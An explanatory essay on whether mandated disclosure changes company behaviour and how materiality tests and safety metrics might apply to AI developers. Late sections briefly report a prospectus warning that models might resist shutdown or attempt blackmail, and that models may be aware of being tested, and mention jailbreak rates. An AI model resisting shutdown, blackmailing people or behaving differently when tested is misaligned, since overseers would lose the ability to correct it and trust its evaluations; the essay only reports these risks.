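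Water customers had almost no way to react. They cannot switch supplier, and drinking accounts for perhaps 3% of the water a household uses, so even a mass move to bottled water would barely reduce a supplier's income. Bennear and Olmstead at first thought that suppliers feared a political backlash. They considered it unlikely that suppliers had learned anything from the reports, because suppliers already had to collect the same data for the state. After studying the national data, they came to nearly the opposite view. Suppliers improved by similar amounts whatever their customers' income, race or politics, which political pressure does not easily explain, so Baker and colleagues suggest that writing the report led suppliers to find and fix problems. However, they had no data on what happened inside the suppliers, and the fact that suppliers already had the data still counts somewhat against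 this explanation.

Nobody has established who put pressure on the British companies. Downar and colleagues describe a "pillory" effect, in which managers cut emissions because they expect customers, employees and investors to hold their reported emissions against them. More than two-thirds of the British companies were already reporting emissions voluntarily, so the law mainly added an official total to the annual report.

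Readers who do react may protect themselves without putting pressure on the company. After American states made drillers disclose the chemicals they use in fracking, people in affected areas bought bottled water, according to Chicago Booth. The speed of disclosure can also matter. In North Carolina, households that heard of a water violation within one day bought 40% more bottled water, while later notices had no effect, as Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions* reports. An annual report would come too late to prompt this response.

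### Restaurant grades and the disputed health benefit

Los Angeles restaurant grades are legally a disclosure duty, although they look like a label. They count as disclosure because a restaurant has to post its letter grade even if it is a C. The county adopted the grades in December 1997, a month after a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurant hygiene grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Hygiene scores had made no difference to a restaurant's revenue before the grades were introduced, but afterwards a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than one with a B. They also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

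Higher restaurant hygiene scores do not prove that kitchens got cleaner, because an inspector who knows that a C will hang in the window may round the score up. The hospital figure was meant to settle this doubt. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that Los Angeles inspectors became more lenient, and describes research by Daniel Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

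Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, began to doubt the hospital result while planning a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. They calculated that hospital admissions vary too much by chance for the trial to detect even a 20% effect. To find out why Los Angeles had been so different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California, with hospital admissions in Los Angeles peaking around 1994, and illness was already falling when the grades were introduced. The rest of the state had no comparable spike, so Los Angeles would have looked like a success by comparison with or without the grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to nearby counties that had changed nothing about their restaurants, they found nearly the same "effect".

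They also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. One was falling and the other rising. With Southern California as the comparison, dropping that assumption changed the estimate from a fall of about a quarter to no fall.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but conceded that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades may also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but it cannot explain why admissions had been dropping since 1994. Ho and colleagues' argument seems stronger. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but without the hospital data it is less certain that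 the higher scores meant cleaner food.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grades since the original study, and in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified, someone cited its finding that illness fell. Nobody rechecked that finding for about 15 years. Showing that an AI label reduces harm will be even harder, because serious AI incidents are probably rarer than food poisoning and may also come in clusters.

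Restaurants also offer some evidence on what happens when sellers can choose whether to display a mark, as they could with a claim-triggered label. Some cities in Los Angeles County were slow to make display compulsory, and restaurants there improved almost as much as those elsewhere, though they may have expected the rule to reach them soon. Under a different, voluntary scheme, restaurants posted their grades after only 58% of inspections, according to *Incomplete Disclosure*. The best A restaurants often did not post theirs, while weaker A restaurants and better B restaurants used the grade to stand out. If AI developers behaved the same way, buyers could not safely conclude that a model without a safety label is unsafe.

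Grades also work better when they appear where people make their choice. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that put San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to the others, and by a further 9% once a warning appeared on the page. Restaurants that got a warning were less likely to get a second one.

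### Food labels and privacy labels

Food labels have affected both shoppers and manufacturers. *A Meta-analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin et al., 2018) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. According to summaries by M3 India (2018) and World Obesity, people who saw labels took in 6.6% less energy and 10.6% less fat, and ate more vegetables. Their intake of salt, saturated fat, fruit and whole grain did not change significantly.

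Manufacturers, meanwhile, reduced the sodium and artificial trans fat in their products. A soup with less salt has less salt even for people who never read the label. The pooled results are therefore consistent with labels improving health even if few people read them, as long as manufacturers think somebody might. Reformulation works because food companies can measure salt cheaply and know how to remove it. AI developers have less certain methods for making a model answer fewer dangerous requests.

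Privacy labels in app stores are a more worrying precedent, because nobody checks them. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to disclose on a standard label what data their app collects and whether they use it to track people. Ali, Balash and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty is the Best Policy*, trained a language model to read the privacy policies of 474,669 apps and compared the policies with the labels. Of the apps labelled "Data Not Collected", 97% had a policy that indicated otherwise.

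Some of that 97% of labels may still be accurate, because many developers copy their privacy policy from a template, which may mention data that the app never touches. *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (Koch, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) instead compared labels with the data that 1,687 apps actually sent. *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reviews such studies and reports significant discrepancies whether researchers looked at traffic, program code or policies.

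Alsahdi and colleagues also tracked 926,240 apps for four years, and fewer than 6% ever changed their label. Most changes disclosed more data collection, but they did not bring the labels closer to the privacy policies. To find out why, the researchers emailed 7,000 developers, received 128 answers and interviewed 19 people. Most of the errors seemed to come more from confusion than fraud. Developers build apps with advertising and analytics code from other companies, and they often cannot see what that code collects. Many also valued the label as a way to market their app as privacy-friendly, which gives them little incentive to look for data collection they would have to disclose.

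A business that builds a product on someone else's AI model can fill in a safety label honestly and still be wrong, because it doesn't know how the model was trained or what changed in the last update.

### The results side by side

| Case | Result | Main challenge | Measurable and comparable? | Hard to fake? | Reader with power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety (Christensen and colleagues) | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% | The disaster may have affected SEC-registered owners more | Yes | Yes, inspectors write the citations | Investors |
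| UK carbon reporting (Downar and colleagues) | Emissions down about 8% | 24 British firms, and the effect faded after about two years | Yes | Mostly, because the EU register holds verified figures | Unclear |
| Water reports (Baker and colleagues) | Health violations down about 33% | Suppliers can sample selectively | Yes, against legal limits | Partly | Regulators more than customers |
| Restaurant grades (Jin and Leslie; Ho and colleagues) | Scores up 5%, an A earns 5% more than a B | A salmonella outbreak probably explains the fall in illness | Partly, because inspectors differ | Partly, because inspectors may round up | Diners |
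| Food labels (Shangguan and colleagues) | Energy intake down 6.6%, less sodium and trans fat in products | No clear change in how much salt or saturated fat people ate | Yes | Partly, because a laboratory can test food but regulators rarely do | Shoppers |
| App privacy labels (Ali and colleagues) | 97% of "Data Not Collected" apps have a policy that indicates otherwise | Template policies may overstate collection | Poorly | No | Users, who can decline to install |

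The evidence of improvement is strongest for the mines and the water suppliers, and in both cases the disclosed figure was the number of breaches of a legal standard. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but the privacy labels, which had no standard and no one checking them, were the least accurate.

### The debate over mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have made the best-known case against mandated disclosure, which they called a "spectacular failure" in 2011. Their central point, as Shen and colleagues summarise it, is that most people find the flood of mandatory information neither comprehensible nor useful. *Imposing mandatory disclosure policies on businesses is a popular tool*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, applies this criticism to ESG reporting. It argues that legislators like disclosure because it requires little of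 them and looks like action. In its account, readers get more detail than they can use, and companies have to produce overlapping reports for several agencies, which is hardest on small firms. In one study it cites, people could answer only about half of the questions on what they had just learned, even after researchers had put it in plain language and gone over it by phone.

Much of the evidence suggests that Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right about ordinary readers. Few European savers had heard of the SFDR, and Alsahdi and colleagues cite research in which privacy labels left more than half of users' privacy questions unanswered. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider were probably too quick to conclude that companies will not respond. Water suppliers cut their violations regardless of who their customers were or how they delivered the report. In the mines, it was enough for investors and managers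 to pay attention.

Fung, Graham and Weil argue in *Full Disclosure* that the design of a disclosure law determines whether it works. According to Shen and colleagues, their review of 18 policies found that poor information and loopholes frequently made disclosure ineffective or even counterproductive. Their model of good design was the Los Angeles restaurant grade, but Ho and colleagues point out that their evidence for it came entirely from that one county. Even sceptics of disclosure once treated the grades as an exception, so both sides relied on a health benefit that probably did not exist. Ben-Shahar and Schneider later doubted the "sensational" fall in illness.

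The mine study fits the view of Fung et al. that information works when it arrives where people make decisions, provided those people can include fund managers. Under the law, scattered records were added up by company and put in a document that investors already read. The water reports fit this view less well, since delivering them made so little difference.

Neither side gives enough weight to the other rules in force. A mine with a long list of citations also faced fines and sometimes closure, a water supplier had legal limits to meet, and the British companies' factories were in a carbon market. Bennear and Olmstead say that disclosure complemented the existing water rules and did not replace them. A law that makes AI developers publish test results without setting limits on those results would lack that support. Developers would also have to create many of the figures first, whereas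 the mines, factories and water suppliers already had theirs on file. Economists can measure a disclosure law's effect only on things that people already count, so these successes may be a weaker guide to harms that nobody yet knows how to count.

Even where disclosure works, legislators cannot set the strength of the incentive it creates, as Christian Leuz, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago, argued in a discussion that ProMarket published. He summarized research showing that companies cut greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% to 12% when they had to disclose them, and that disclosure of fracking chemicals reduced water pollution by 10% to 15%. Economists would want to charge polluters the full cost of the damage, as a carbon tax can. With disclosure, the pressure on a company depends on how its customers and investors respond, and Leuz sees no reason to expect that pressure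 to match the damage.

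## Deciding what is material

Congress specifically required mine owners to report citations, proposed fines and deaths. Nobody can yet write such a specific list for AI, and most company reporting law doesn't rely on one. It requires companies to publish whatever is *material*, meaning important enough that leaving it out or misstating it could change a reader's decision. What a company must publish therefore depends on which readers the law is meant to inform. An investor deciding whether to sell shares needs different facts from an official deciding whether to restrict a model.

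### The American investor test

The American definition of a material fact comes from a takeover dispute, *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC Industries, and in 1969 the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of TSC's assets to National. A shareholder sued, claiming that the companies' joint statement left out facts about National's control over TSC and the value of the offer. An appeals court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, because it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The person suing does not have to prove that anyone would have voted differently. The Court worried that under a looser test, managers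 afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information".

Under this test, the importance of a fact depends on what readers already know. TSC's shareholders had learned from the statement that National owned 34% of the company and had nominated five of its ten directors, so the Court would not assume that they also needed to know that National's president chaired TSC's board. By the same logic, disclosing a developer's poor test score adds little if an outside evaluator has already published it, but a lot if nobody else has tested the model.

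Most serious AI harms have not happened yet, and the U.S. Supreme Court considered how to judge the materiality of uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a supplier to the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was in contact with a buyer. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued. The company's lawyers argued that talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure, but the Court declined to set a fixed rule. It said that materiality depends on the probability of the event balanced against its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". NYU Law's case summary, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, describes this as probability multiplied by magnitude. That is a natural reading, though the Court also quoted an advisory committee's view that no numerical formula would work.

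In 2011 the Court rejected another fixed line, a drug maker's argument that reports of harm from its product were material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk (*Supreme Court rejects bright lines materiality test*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer). An AI developer probably could not use that defence either, because a handful of reports that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm could matter to investors long before anyone could prove an increase in risk.

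A company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is material. In *Basic*, the Court noted that silence is not misleading under the anti-fraud rule unless the company has a duty to disclose. That duty has to come from something other than materiality, such as a form that every company must file. If no such duty exists, the invented developer C, which says nothing about safety, could keep an alarming test result to itself without committing fraud.

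### The international and European definitions

IFRS S1, the International Sustainability Standards Board's general standard for reporting to investors, covers sustainability risks that could reasonably be expected to affect a company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. According to *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, such standards usually define information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. For financial reports, these are current and potential investors, lenders and other creditors.

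This wording seems a little looser than the American "substantial likelihood". Including lenders may matter more for AI. A lender gains nothing extra when a risky product succeeds but can lose the whole loan if the company fails, so a small chance of ruin should worry lenders more than shareholders.

The EU's sustainability reporting standards use *double materiality*, under which a matter is material if it passes either of two tests. *Financial materiality* covers what matters to investors. *Impact materiality* covers the company's effects on people, society and the environment, even if they never cost the company anything. The EU adopted revised standards in July 2026, which apply from the 2027 financial year. The Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards many companies use voluntarily, considers only impact. Partnership on AI suggests judging an impact's severity by how many people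 it affects, how gravely, and whether they can be restored to their earlier state.

### One accident, two answers

Suppose a developer estimates a 0.5% chance each year that its model will cause a certain accident. The accident would cost the company $2 billion in lost customers, repairs and legal bills, and it would cost people outside the company $200 billion. Multiplying each loss by the probability gives an expected loss of $10 million a year for the company and $1 billion a year for the others.

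Whether investors would care about $10 million depends on the size of the company. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The expected loss is about 0.06% of that revenue, which would hardly alter the total mix. For a start-up worth $1 billion, the same accident would mean bankruptcy, and its investors would want to know. The same danger to the public is therefore less material for larger developers, although they are the ones that can afford to train the most powerful models.

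A reader who cares about effects on people would reach the opposite answer, because $1 billion a year is a great deal of expected harm no matter who causes it.

| Test | Whose decision counts | Is the accident material for a very large developer? |
|---|---|---|
| US securities law | A reasonable investor | Probably not |
| IFRS S1 | Investors, lenders and other creditors | Probably not, though lenders might disagree |
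| EU standards | Those readers, plus others concerned with the company's effects, such as governments and civil society groups | Yes, because of its impact |
| Global Reporting Initiative | Readers concerned with the company's effects | Yes |

The gap would close if the company had to pay for all the harm. Its expected loss would then be 0.5% of $202 billion, or just over $1 billion a year, and shareholders would have about as much reason to worry as the victims. Limited liability prevents this, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the company is worth $50 billion and loses $2 billion of its own in the accident, the victims can collect at most $48 billion and must bear the remaining $152 billion themselves. The shareholders' expected loss is $250 million a year, and it would be the same if the accident were four times as large.

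Insurance can widen the gap further. In the first version of the example, the company loses only its own $2 billion. If a policy covers $1.5 billion of that, the company's expected loss from the accident falls to $2.5 million a year. The company also pays a premium, probably somewhat more than the $7.5 million a year that the insurer expects to pay out, but investors see a routine expense in place of a possible $1.5 billion loss. The strangers' loss does not change. Premiums based on test results would tend to narrow the gap, but liability policies have upper limits, and an insurer has no financial reason to count harm above them.

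The 0.5% is invented but not extravagant. Saeri and colleagues draw on a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. With no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Those are guesses about the whole world, though, and no one developer would account for all the danger.

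### Fitting AI into the filings that investors read

One proposal accepts the investor test and tries to make it more effective. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examines Form 8-K, the notice that listed American companies must file within four business days of certain significant events. Between November 2022 and September 2025, 1,741 companies filed 7,856 notices related to AI. A language model classified those with enough readable text as positive (4,952, about two-thirds), negative (1,367) or neutral (1,121). Most notices concerned commercial deals and financial results, and safety rarely came up. Companies often used the form's catch-all section for voluntary news, which the researchers take as a sign that they don't know where AI events belong.

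The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies use these notices to announce contracts, which are good news, and nobody knows how many material AI incidents happened in those three years. The count therefore cannot show how many incidents companies did not disclose. The researchers' evidence on annual reports is more informative. In 2024, 56% of the Fortune 500 listed AI as a risk, but an academic study the researchers cite found that companies such as Netflix and Salesforce did so only in boilerplate.

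Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to copy its 2023 rule on cybersecurity, under which companies report a material breach within four business days and describe their defences every year. Their proposal has five parts:

- SEC guidance would explain in plain English which AI events are material.
- Form 8-K would get its own item for AI incidents.
- Annual reports would have a standing section on how the company uses and oversees AI, with tags that let computers compare companies.
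- The SEC would keep prosecuting false claims about AI.
- Congress would make it harder for very large companies to stay private. Since 2012 a company has generally had to register only once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, up from 500, and a vehicle that pools many investors counts as one. The researchers would count everyone inside the vehicle, and would cap the main private fundraising route at, for example, $1 billion or 250 shareholders.

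The plan's advantages are that the SEC, the forms and the case law already exist, and that the mine study found that investors react to safety news in companies' financial filings. Its weakness is that it defines an AI incident as a development from the use of AI that has "a meaningful effect on the business". Its examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of a supplier's model. If a model helped a criminal to attack a hospital, the developer would have nothing to report until the consequences affected its own finances. The proposal does list harmful-output and jailbreak rates (how often users get past a model's safeguards) among the figures that should make a company consider filing, but a jump in those rates would not be material unless it also mattered to the business.

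Partnership on AI changes even less. Its July 2026 draft adds no definition of materiality and tells companies to use the one their jurisdiction or reporting standard already applies. It suggests what to say about AI under four headings that most standards share: governance, strategy, the management of impacts and risks, and metrics and targets. It also tells companies to leave out anything immaterial, even if a standard lists it. This is practical because none of the main standards has an AI topic and companies could use the draft immediately. But it extends the standards' disagreement about materiality to AI. In the accident example, a developer reporting under the EU standards would have to describe the danger to strangers, while one that files only with the SEC could probably leave it out.

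### What companies say now

Without firm rules, the largest companies say little about the dangers that experts fear most. Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk in their public documents. The number of companies that mentioned a risk had no detectable relation to how severe experts thought it was (the correlation was -0.16, with a margin of error that easily includes zero). Four companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or deception, and none mentioned the race between developers to release models quickly. Seventy-one described some safeguard, but they rarely said which risk it was for.

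The researchers think this fits a pattern in which companies report threats to their own finances and neglect costs that fall on others. Part of this has a more innocent explanation, since a supermarket chain has little to say about dangerous capabilities. But that doesn't explain why companies that build general-purpose models also seldom mentioned misalignment.

Anthropic, one of the unlisted developers missing from that sample, filed to go public in October 2026, and its prospectus shows what a company can tell investors about safety when it wants to. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might "resist shutdown" or attempt blackmail, according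 to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

A reader can tell from this that the company takes the dangers seriously, but not how large it thinks they are. The passages that reporters quoted name hazards without giving a probability or a test result, and they present the harm as harm to the company. Mint quotes a warning that models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation or damage to Anthropic's reputation and "could adversely affect our business". Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing* quotes a statement in an earlier draft that models' possible awareness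 of being tested puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". That draft did not give Anthropic's spending on safety research, though Anthropic had published elsewhere that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July.

The list is probably this long for legal reasons. Under American law, investors can sue over omissions in the document that a company files for a public offering, so its lawyers have good reason to include every danger they can think of. At ninety-three pages, the list comes close to the avalanche of trivial information that the Supreme Court feared in 1976.

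### Whether investors would count a catastrophe

Anthropic's filing uses the word "existential," which is some evidence against the complaint that investor materiality misses catastrophic harm. A year earlier, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argued in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that company filings should cover AI risks from commercial pressure, but not the risk of a runaway superintelligence. They also concede that no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk.

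A narrower version of the complaint holds up. Investors can learn that a catastrophe is possible, because it would ruin the company too. But once the damage exceeds the value of their shares, they have no financial reason to learn how much worse it would be for everyone else. In the example with the $50 billion company, that excess is about three-quarters of the harm.

Investors who own shares in almost every company might care more about the accident. Suppose a pension fund holds 5% of every listed company, and a quarter of the strangers' $200 billion loss falls on other listed companies. The fund loses $100 million on the developer and $2.5 billion on the rest of its portfolio, so its total loss is 26 times its loss on the developer alone. But the existing tests mostly leave out these other losses. IFRS S1 is about the reporting company's own prospects, and in *Basic* the U.S. Supreme Court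 spoke of an event's significance "to the issuer of the securities". The fund would also have no financial reason to worry about a harm that doesn't affect share prices, such as deaths in a country with no stock market.

### How far impact reaches

Critics of impact materiality usually complain that it sets no limit on what counts as material. Investors make only a few decisions, mainly whether to buy, sell or vote, so a judge can identify the facts relevant to those decisions. The public's decisions are far more varied. Partnership on AI at one point tells companies that information "is material if it helps someone make a decision", and almost any fact would pass that test.

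Rose (2021), in *Should the Securities and Exchange Commission Adopt a Mandatory ESG-Disclosure Framework?*, discusses a bill passed by the House of Representatives that would make listed companies publish "ESG metrics" but left the SEC to decide what those were. Rose argued that the SEC lacks the expertise and the democratic mandate to choose among social causes. Leading private frameworks already listed dozens of items, and sustainability reports commonly ran past 100 pages. Rose also expected more lawsuits in which shareholders claim, after an accident lowers a company's share price, that its earlier statements about safety were half-truths. These suits are hard to get dismissed early even when weak, and some law firms already advise companies to keep ESG statements vague.

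Rose mostly objects to putting such disclosures in SEC filings, and some people who favour disclosure agree. Rose cites the law professor Ann Lipton, who argues that advocates must present public concerns as financial risks to get them past the SEC, and that the filings don't cover large private companies anyway. Lipton would create a separate disclosure system for the public. That seems right for AI, but such a system would still need a limit on what companies must disclose. Judging severity by the number of people harmed, the gravity of the harm and whether it can be repaired helps to rank impacts, but it doesn't set a cutoff below which a company can leave them out.

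### A test for AI

The law can limit what counts as material by naming one reader with a definite set of decisions. For harm to strangers, the best candidate is a safety regulator, because it can act for the victims of a future accident, who don't yet know who they are. Its decisions, like an investor's, are also few enough for a court to examine. A usable test would be that *a fact about an AI model is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable safety regulator would consider it important in deciding whether to investigate the model, restrict it or leave it alone.* For harm that has not happened, the company would multiply the probability by the harm to everyone, before subtracting anything for insurance, bankruptcy or limits on what victims can claim.

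This definition keeps the "substantial likelihood" and "total mix" parts of the Supreme Court's test but applies them to a reader other than the investor. How often a model gives useful help with a biological weapon would be material. A day-long outage that cost the developer $500 million and hurt nobody would not be, though investors would expect to see it in the usual filings. The company's tax policy, a legitimate ESG topic, would not be material either.

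It also works better when nobody knows the true probability. If the 0.5% in the example could be anything from 0.05% to 5%, the strangers' expected loss ranges from $100 million to $10 billion a year, and a regulator would want to know about either. The company's own expected loss ranges from $1 million to $100 million, and an investor might well care about the high figure but not the low one.

Legislators would first have to give the regulator real powers, because a fact is material to a regulatory decision only if the regulator is allowed to make that decision. Safety labels are for buyers, so their criteria should cover the facts that would change a buyer's mind about whether a product deserves to be called "safe".

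The developer would still be the first to apply the test to itself, and it has a motive to find its own bad results immaterial. Legislators can reduce this problem by declaring a few figures always material and leaving the general test to cover whatever they did not foresee. In *Basic*, the Court objected that fixed rules of this kind always cover too much or too little. But the Court was judging a fraud claim years after the event, with the facts in front of it. A developer filing every year needs to know in advance what to measure, and a regulator can compare developers only if they have all measured the same thing.

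## Choosing a short list of safety metrics

A legislature that wants to declare a few figures always material must choose them or find someone who can. The most thorough attempt to choose such a list in another field came from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American non-profit founded in 2011. SASB tried to find the few sustainability figures that investors in each industry most need. It published its criteria, so outsiders could test its choices, and economists still disagree about whether those choices were good.

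### How SASB chose its metrics

SASB grouped companies by the sustainability problems they share, whereas most industry classifications use revenue source. Its staff then looked for topics within each group. In *Materiality* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021), SASB told critics that it required evidence of investor interest and of financial impact.

Working groups, made up of industry experts from the investment side, companies and intermediaries according to Corporate Eco Forum's *CEF Spotlight*, commented on the drafts. By April 2016, SASB had provisional standards for 79 industries, and more than 2,800 people had taken part (SASB, 2016). It then planned to consult companies and investors for 12 to 18 months on whether the metrics were useful and affordable. In November 2018 it issued final standards for 77 industries, under a new nine-member board.

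*SASB's Proposed Revisions to Its Conceptual Framework and Rules of Procedure* (Hales and Riesenberg, 2020) describes the tests the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board used to choose topics and metrics. Hales chaired the board and Riesenberg directed its legal policy. A topic had to affect companies' finances and interest investors. The board also considered whether the topic applied to most companies in the industry and whether managers could do anything about it. A metric had to be faithful, meaning that a company that does well on the metric also does well on the topic. Each topic usually had one to three metrics, which together had to be complete enough for a reader to interpret. The board also preferred metrics that were comparable, neutral, verifiable and easy to understand.

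The SASB Standards have an average of six topics and 13 metrics per industry, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Understanding the SASB® Standards*. Each metric has a technical protocol that fixes its definition and scope. The standards also include "activity metrics", which measure the size of a company's operations so that readers can compare large and small firms. But each company decides which topics apply to it. A chemical company that sells nothing to farmers can sensibly leave out genetically modified crops, but a company can also skip a topic that would embarrass it.

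In August 2022 SASB's parent organisation merged into the IFRS Foundation, which also houses the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). Companies that report under IFRS S1 must consider the SASB standards when deciding what to disclose about their industry. Governance & Accountability Institute's *Making the Standards Work Together* (2026) reports that more than 45 jurisdictions are adopting the ISSB's standards or moving to adopt them. The ISSB is revising the SASB standards. In July 2025 it proposed overhauling nine and making smaller changes to 41 others, and in March 2026 it proposed changes to three more. The IFRS Foundation lists the final amendments as still to come.

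### Whether SASB chose well

Khan, Serafeim and Yoon (2016), in *Corporate Sustainability*, tested SASB's choices against share prices. They used SASB's lists to divide the topics in a commercial database of ESG ratings into those that were material for each industry and those that were not. Shares in companies with good ratings on the material topics went on to earn higher returns than shares in companies with poor ones. Good ratings on the other topics made no significant difference. SASB's supporters often cited the result as proof that the method worked.

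Berchicci and King (2022) reproduced the finding, then reran the analysis with many other defensible choices about how to build the scores and set up the statistical model. The link between material topics and returns mostly depended on the original choices, and they concluded that it was probably a statistical artefact.

Their critique is convincing, but it doesn't show that SASB chose a bad list. If investors already know a fact, the share price reflects it, and the fact no longer predicts unusual returns, however important it is. Returns were therefore a poor test of whether the list was good or bad.

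The matching test for AI would be whether a model's safety scores predict the harm it later does. That test is better because the metrics are meant to gauge the risk of harm, but serious incidents are rare, and analysts would have just as many choices about how to analyze the data. A standards body could limit those choices by publishing its method of analysis before the incident data come in.

Another weakness of SASB's method matters more for AI. Rights CoLab, an advocacy group that worked within SASB's framework for a year to improve its coverage of human rights at work, complained that it was unclear when an emerging risk becomes financially material. Most of the worst AI risks are emerging, so a body that waits for evidence of financial impact will probably add metrics for them after the first disaster.

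### Why a single safety score would mislead

Thirteen metrics are still a lot for a newspaper headline, and there will be pressure to combine them into one number. ESG rating agencies already do this, and they disagree with one another. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71, averaging 0.54, whereas the credit ratings of Moody's and S&P have a correlation of about 0.99.

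They traced the disagreement to three causes. Differences in how agencies measure the same topic accounted for 56% of it. For example, one agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of labour lawsuits. Differences in which topics agencies count accounted for 38%, and differences in how they weight each topic accounted for only 6%. They also found that an agency that rated a company well on one topic tended to rate it well on others.

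The weight given to each safety metric could change which AI model looks safer. In an invented example, model P scores 95 out of 100 for politeness, 95 for privacy and 35 for refusing to help with weapons, while model Q scores 70 on all three. With equal weights, P averages 75 and looks safer than Q. If the weapons test counts for half, P falls to 65 and Q looks safer.

The ESG evidence suggests that people should worry more about the tests than about the weights. If a model answers a certain dangerous request 5% of the time, a tester who asks once will usually record a refusal, while one who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. Two honest raters could therefore publish very different scores for the same model even if they agreed on every weight.

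Credit raters agree partly because they all try to predict the same event, a default, and can later see whether it happened. AI safety has no such single event. Until it does, a regulator should fix the method for each of a few metrics and publish the results separately, because in a combined score, a good result for politeness can offset a bad one for helping with weapons.

### A list that grew and was cut

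The EU's company reporting standards illustrate the opposite mistake of requiring too many figures. They cover everything from climate to business conduct, and under double materiality almost every figure was wanted by someone. The 2023 version contained 1,227 separate digital datapoints, according to the *Revised ESRS Draft List of Datapoints & Draft XBRL Taxonomy* (2026) from EFRAG, which drafts the standards for the European Commission. The revised version has 359, a cut of 70.7%.

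*Nya ESRS-förslaget*, an article in the Swedish trade magazine Miljö & Utveckling, reports that the mandatory datapoints alone fell from 783 to 292, of which 84 concern climate. Without those that apply only under certain conditions, 195 remain. A company also leaves out any datapoint that is not material to it.

The European Commission's *Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026) expects the revised standards to cut each company's reporting costs by more than 30%. The standards took effect on 10 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *CSRD Simplification Takes Shape*. Mondaq's *EU Commission Adopts Revised ESRS* explains that reporting is not meant to satisfy every individual reader, and that companies "shall not" report immaterial information, where the old text said they were not required to.

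The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, complained that the EU's cuts take its standards below the global baseline set by the ISSB. Companies that had built systems for the longer list also have to rebuild them, and researchers can no longer follow a figure over time once companies stop reporting it.

The safer course for AI is to start with a few metrics and make it hard to add more. A metric added in 2030 would then have no history from 2027, but a regulator could require developers to keep unpublished records of the metrics that just miss the list.

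### Where the candidates should come from

The metrics that developers already use may be the most practical candidates. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) makes this case from the history of accounting. After the 1929 crash, American accountants standardised methods that businesses had developed over centuries to control their own finances. The securities laws of the 1930s then left the details of company reports to the accountants. O'Reilly wants AI companies to pool their operating metrics in the same way, giving some figures privately to auditors and publishing others.

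Reporting existing figures is cheap, and a company has a reason to keep a figure accurate if its own managers rely on it. The mines and water suppliers that improved also reported existing figures, but those came from inspections and tests that the law required. A developer's own dashboards will show costs, response times and complaints. They are less likely to count people outside the company who were harmed by something a customer did with the model, because the developer doesn't need that number to run its business.

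O'Reilly's AI Disclosures Project also "didn't get very far initially" because the technology was too new for a standard language, according to the foreword to the 2025 essay. It has since turned to the logs and monitoring data that software companies keep, and to building disclosure into the technical protocols that connect AI systems.

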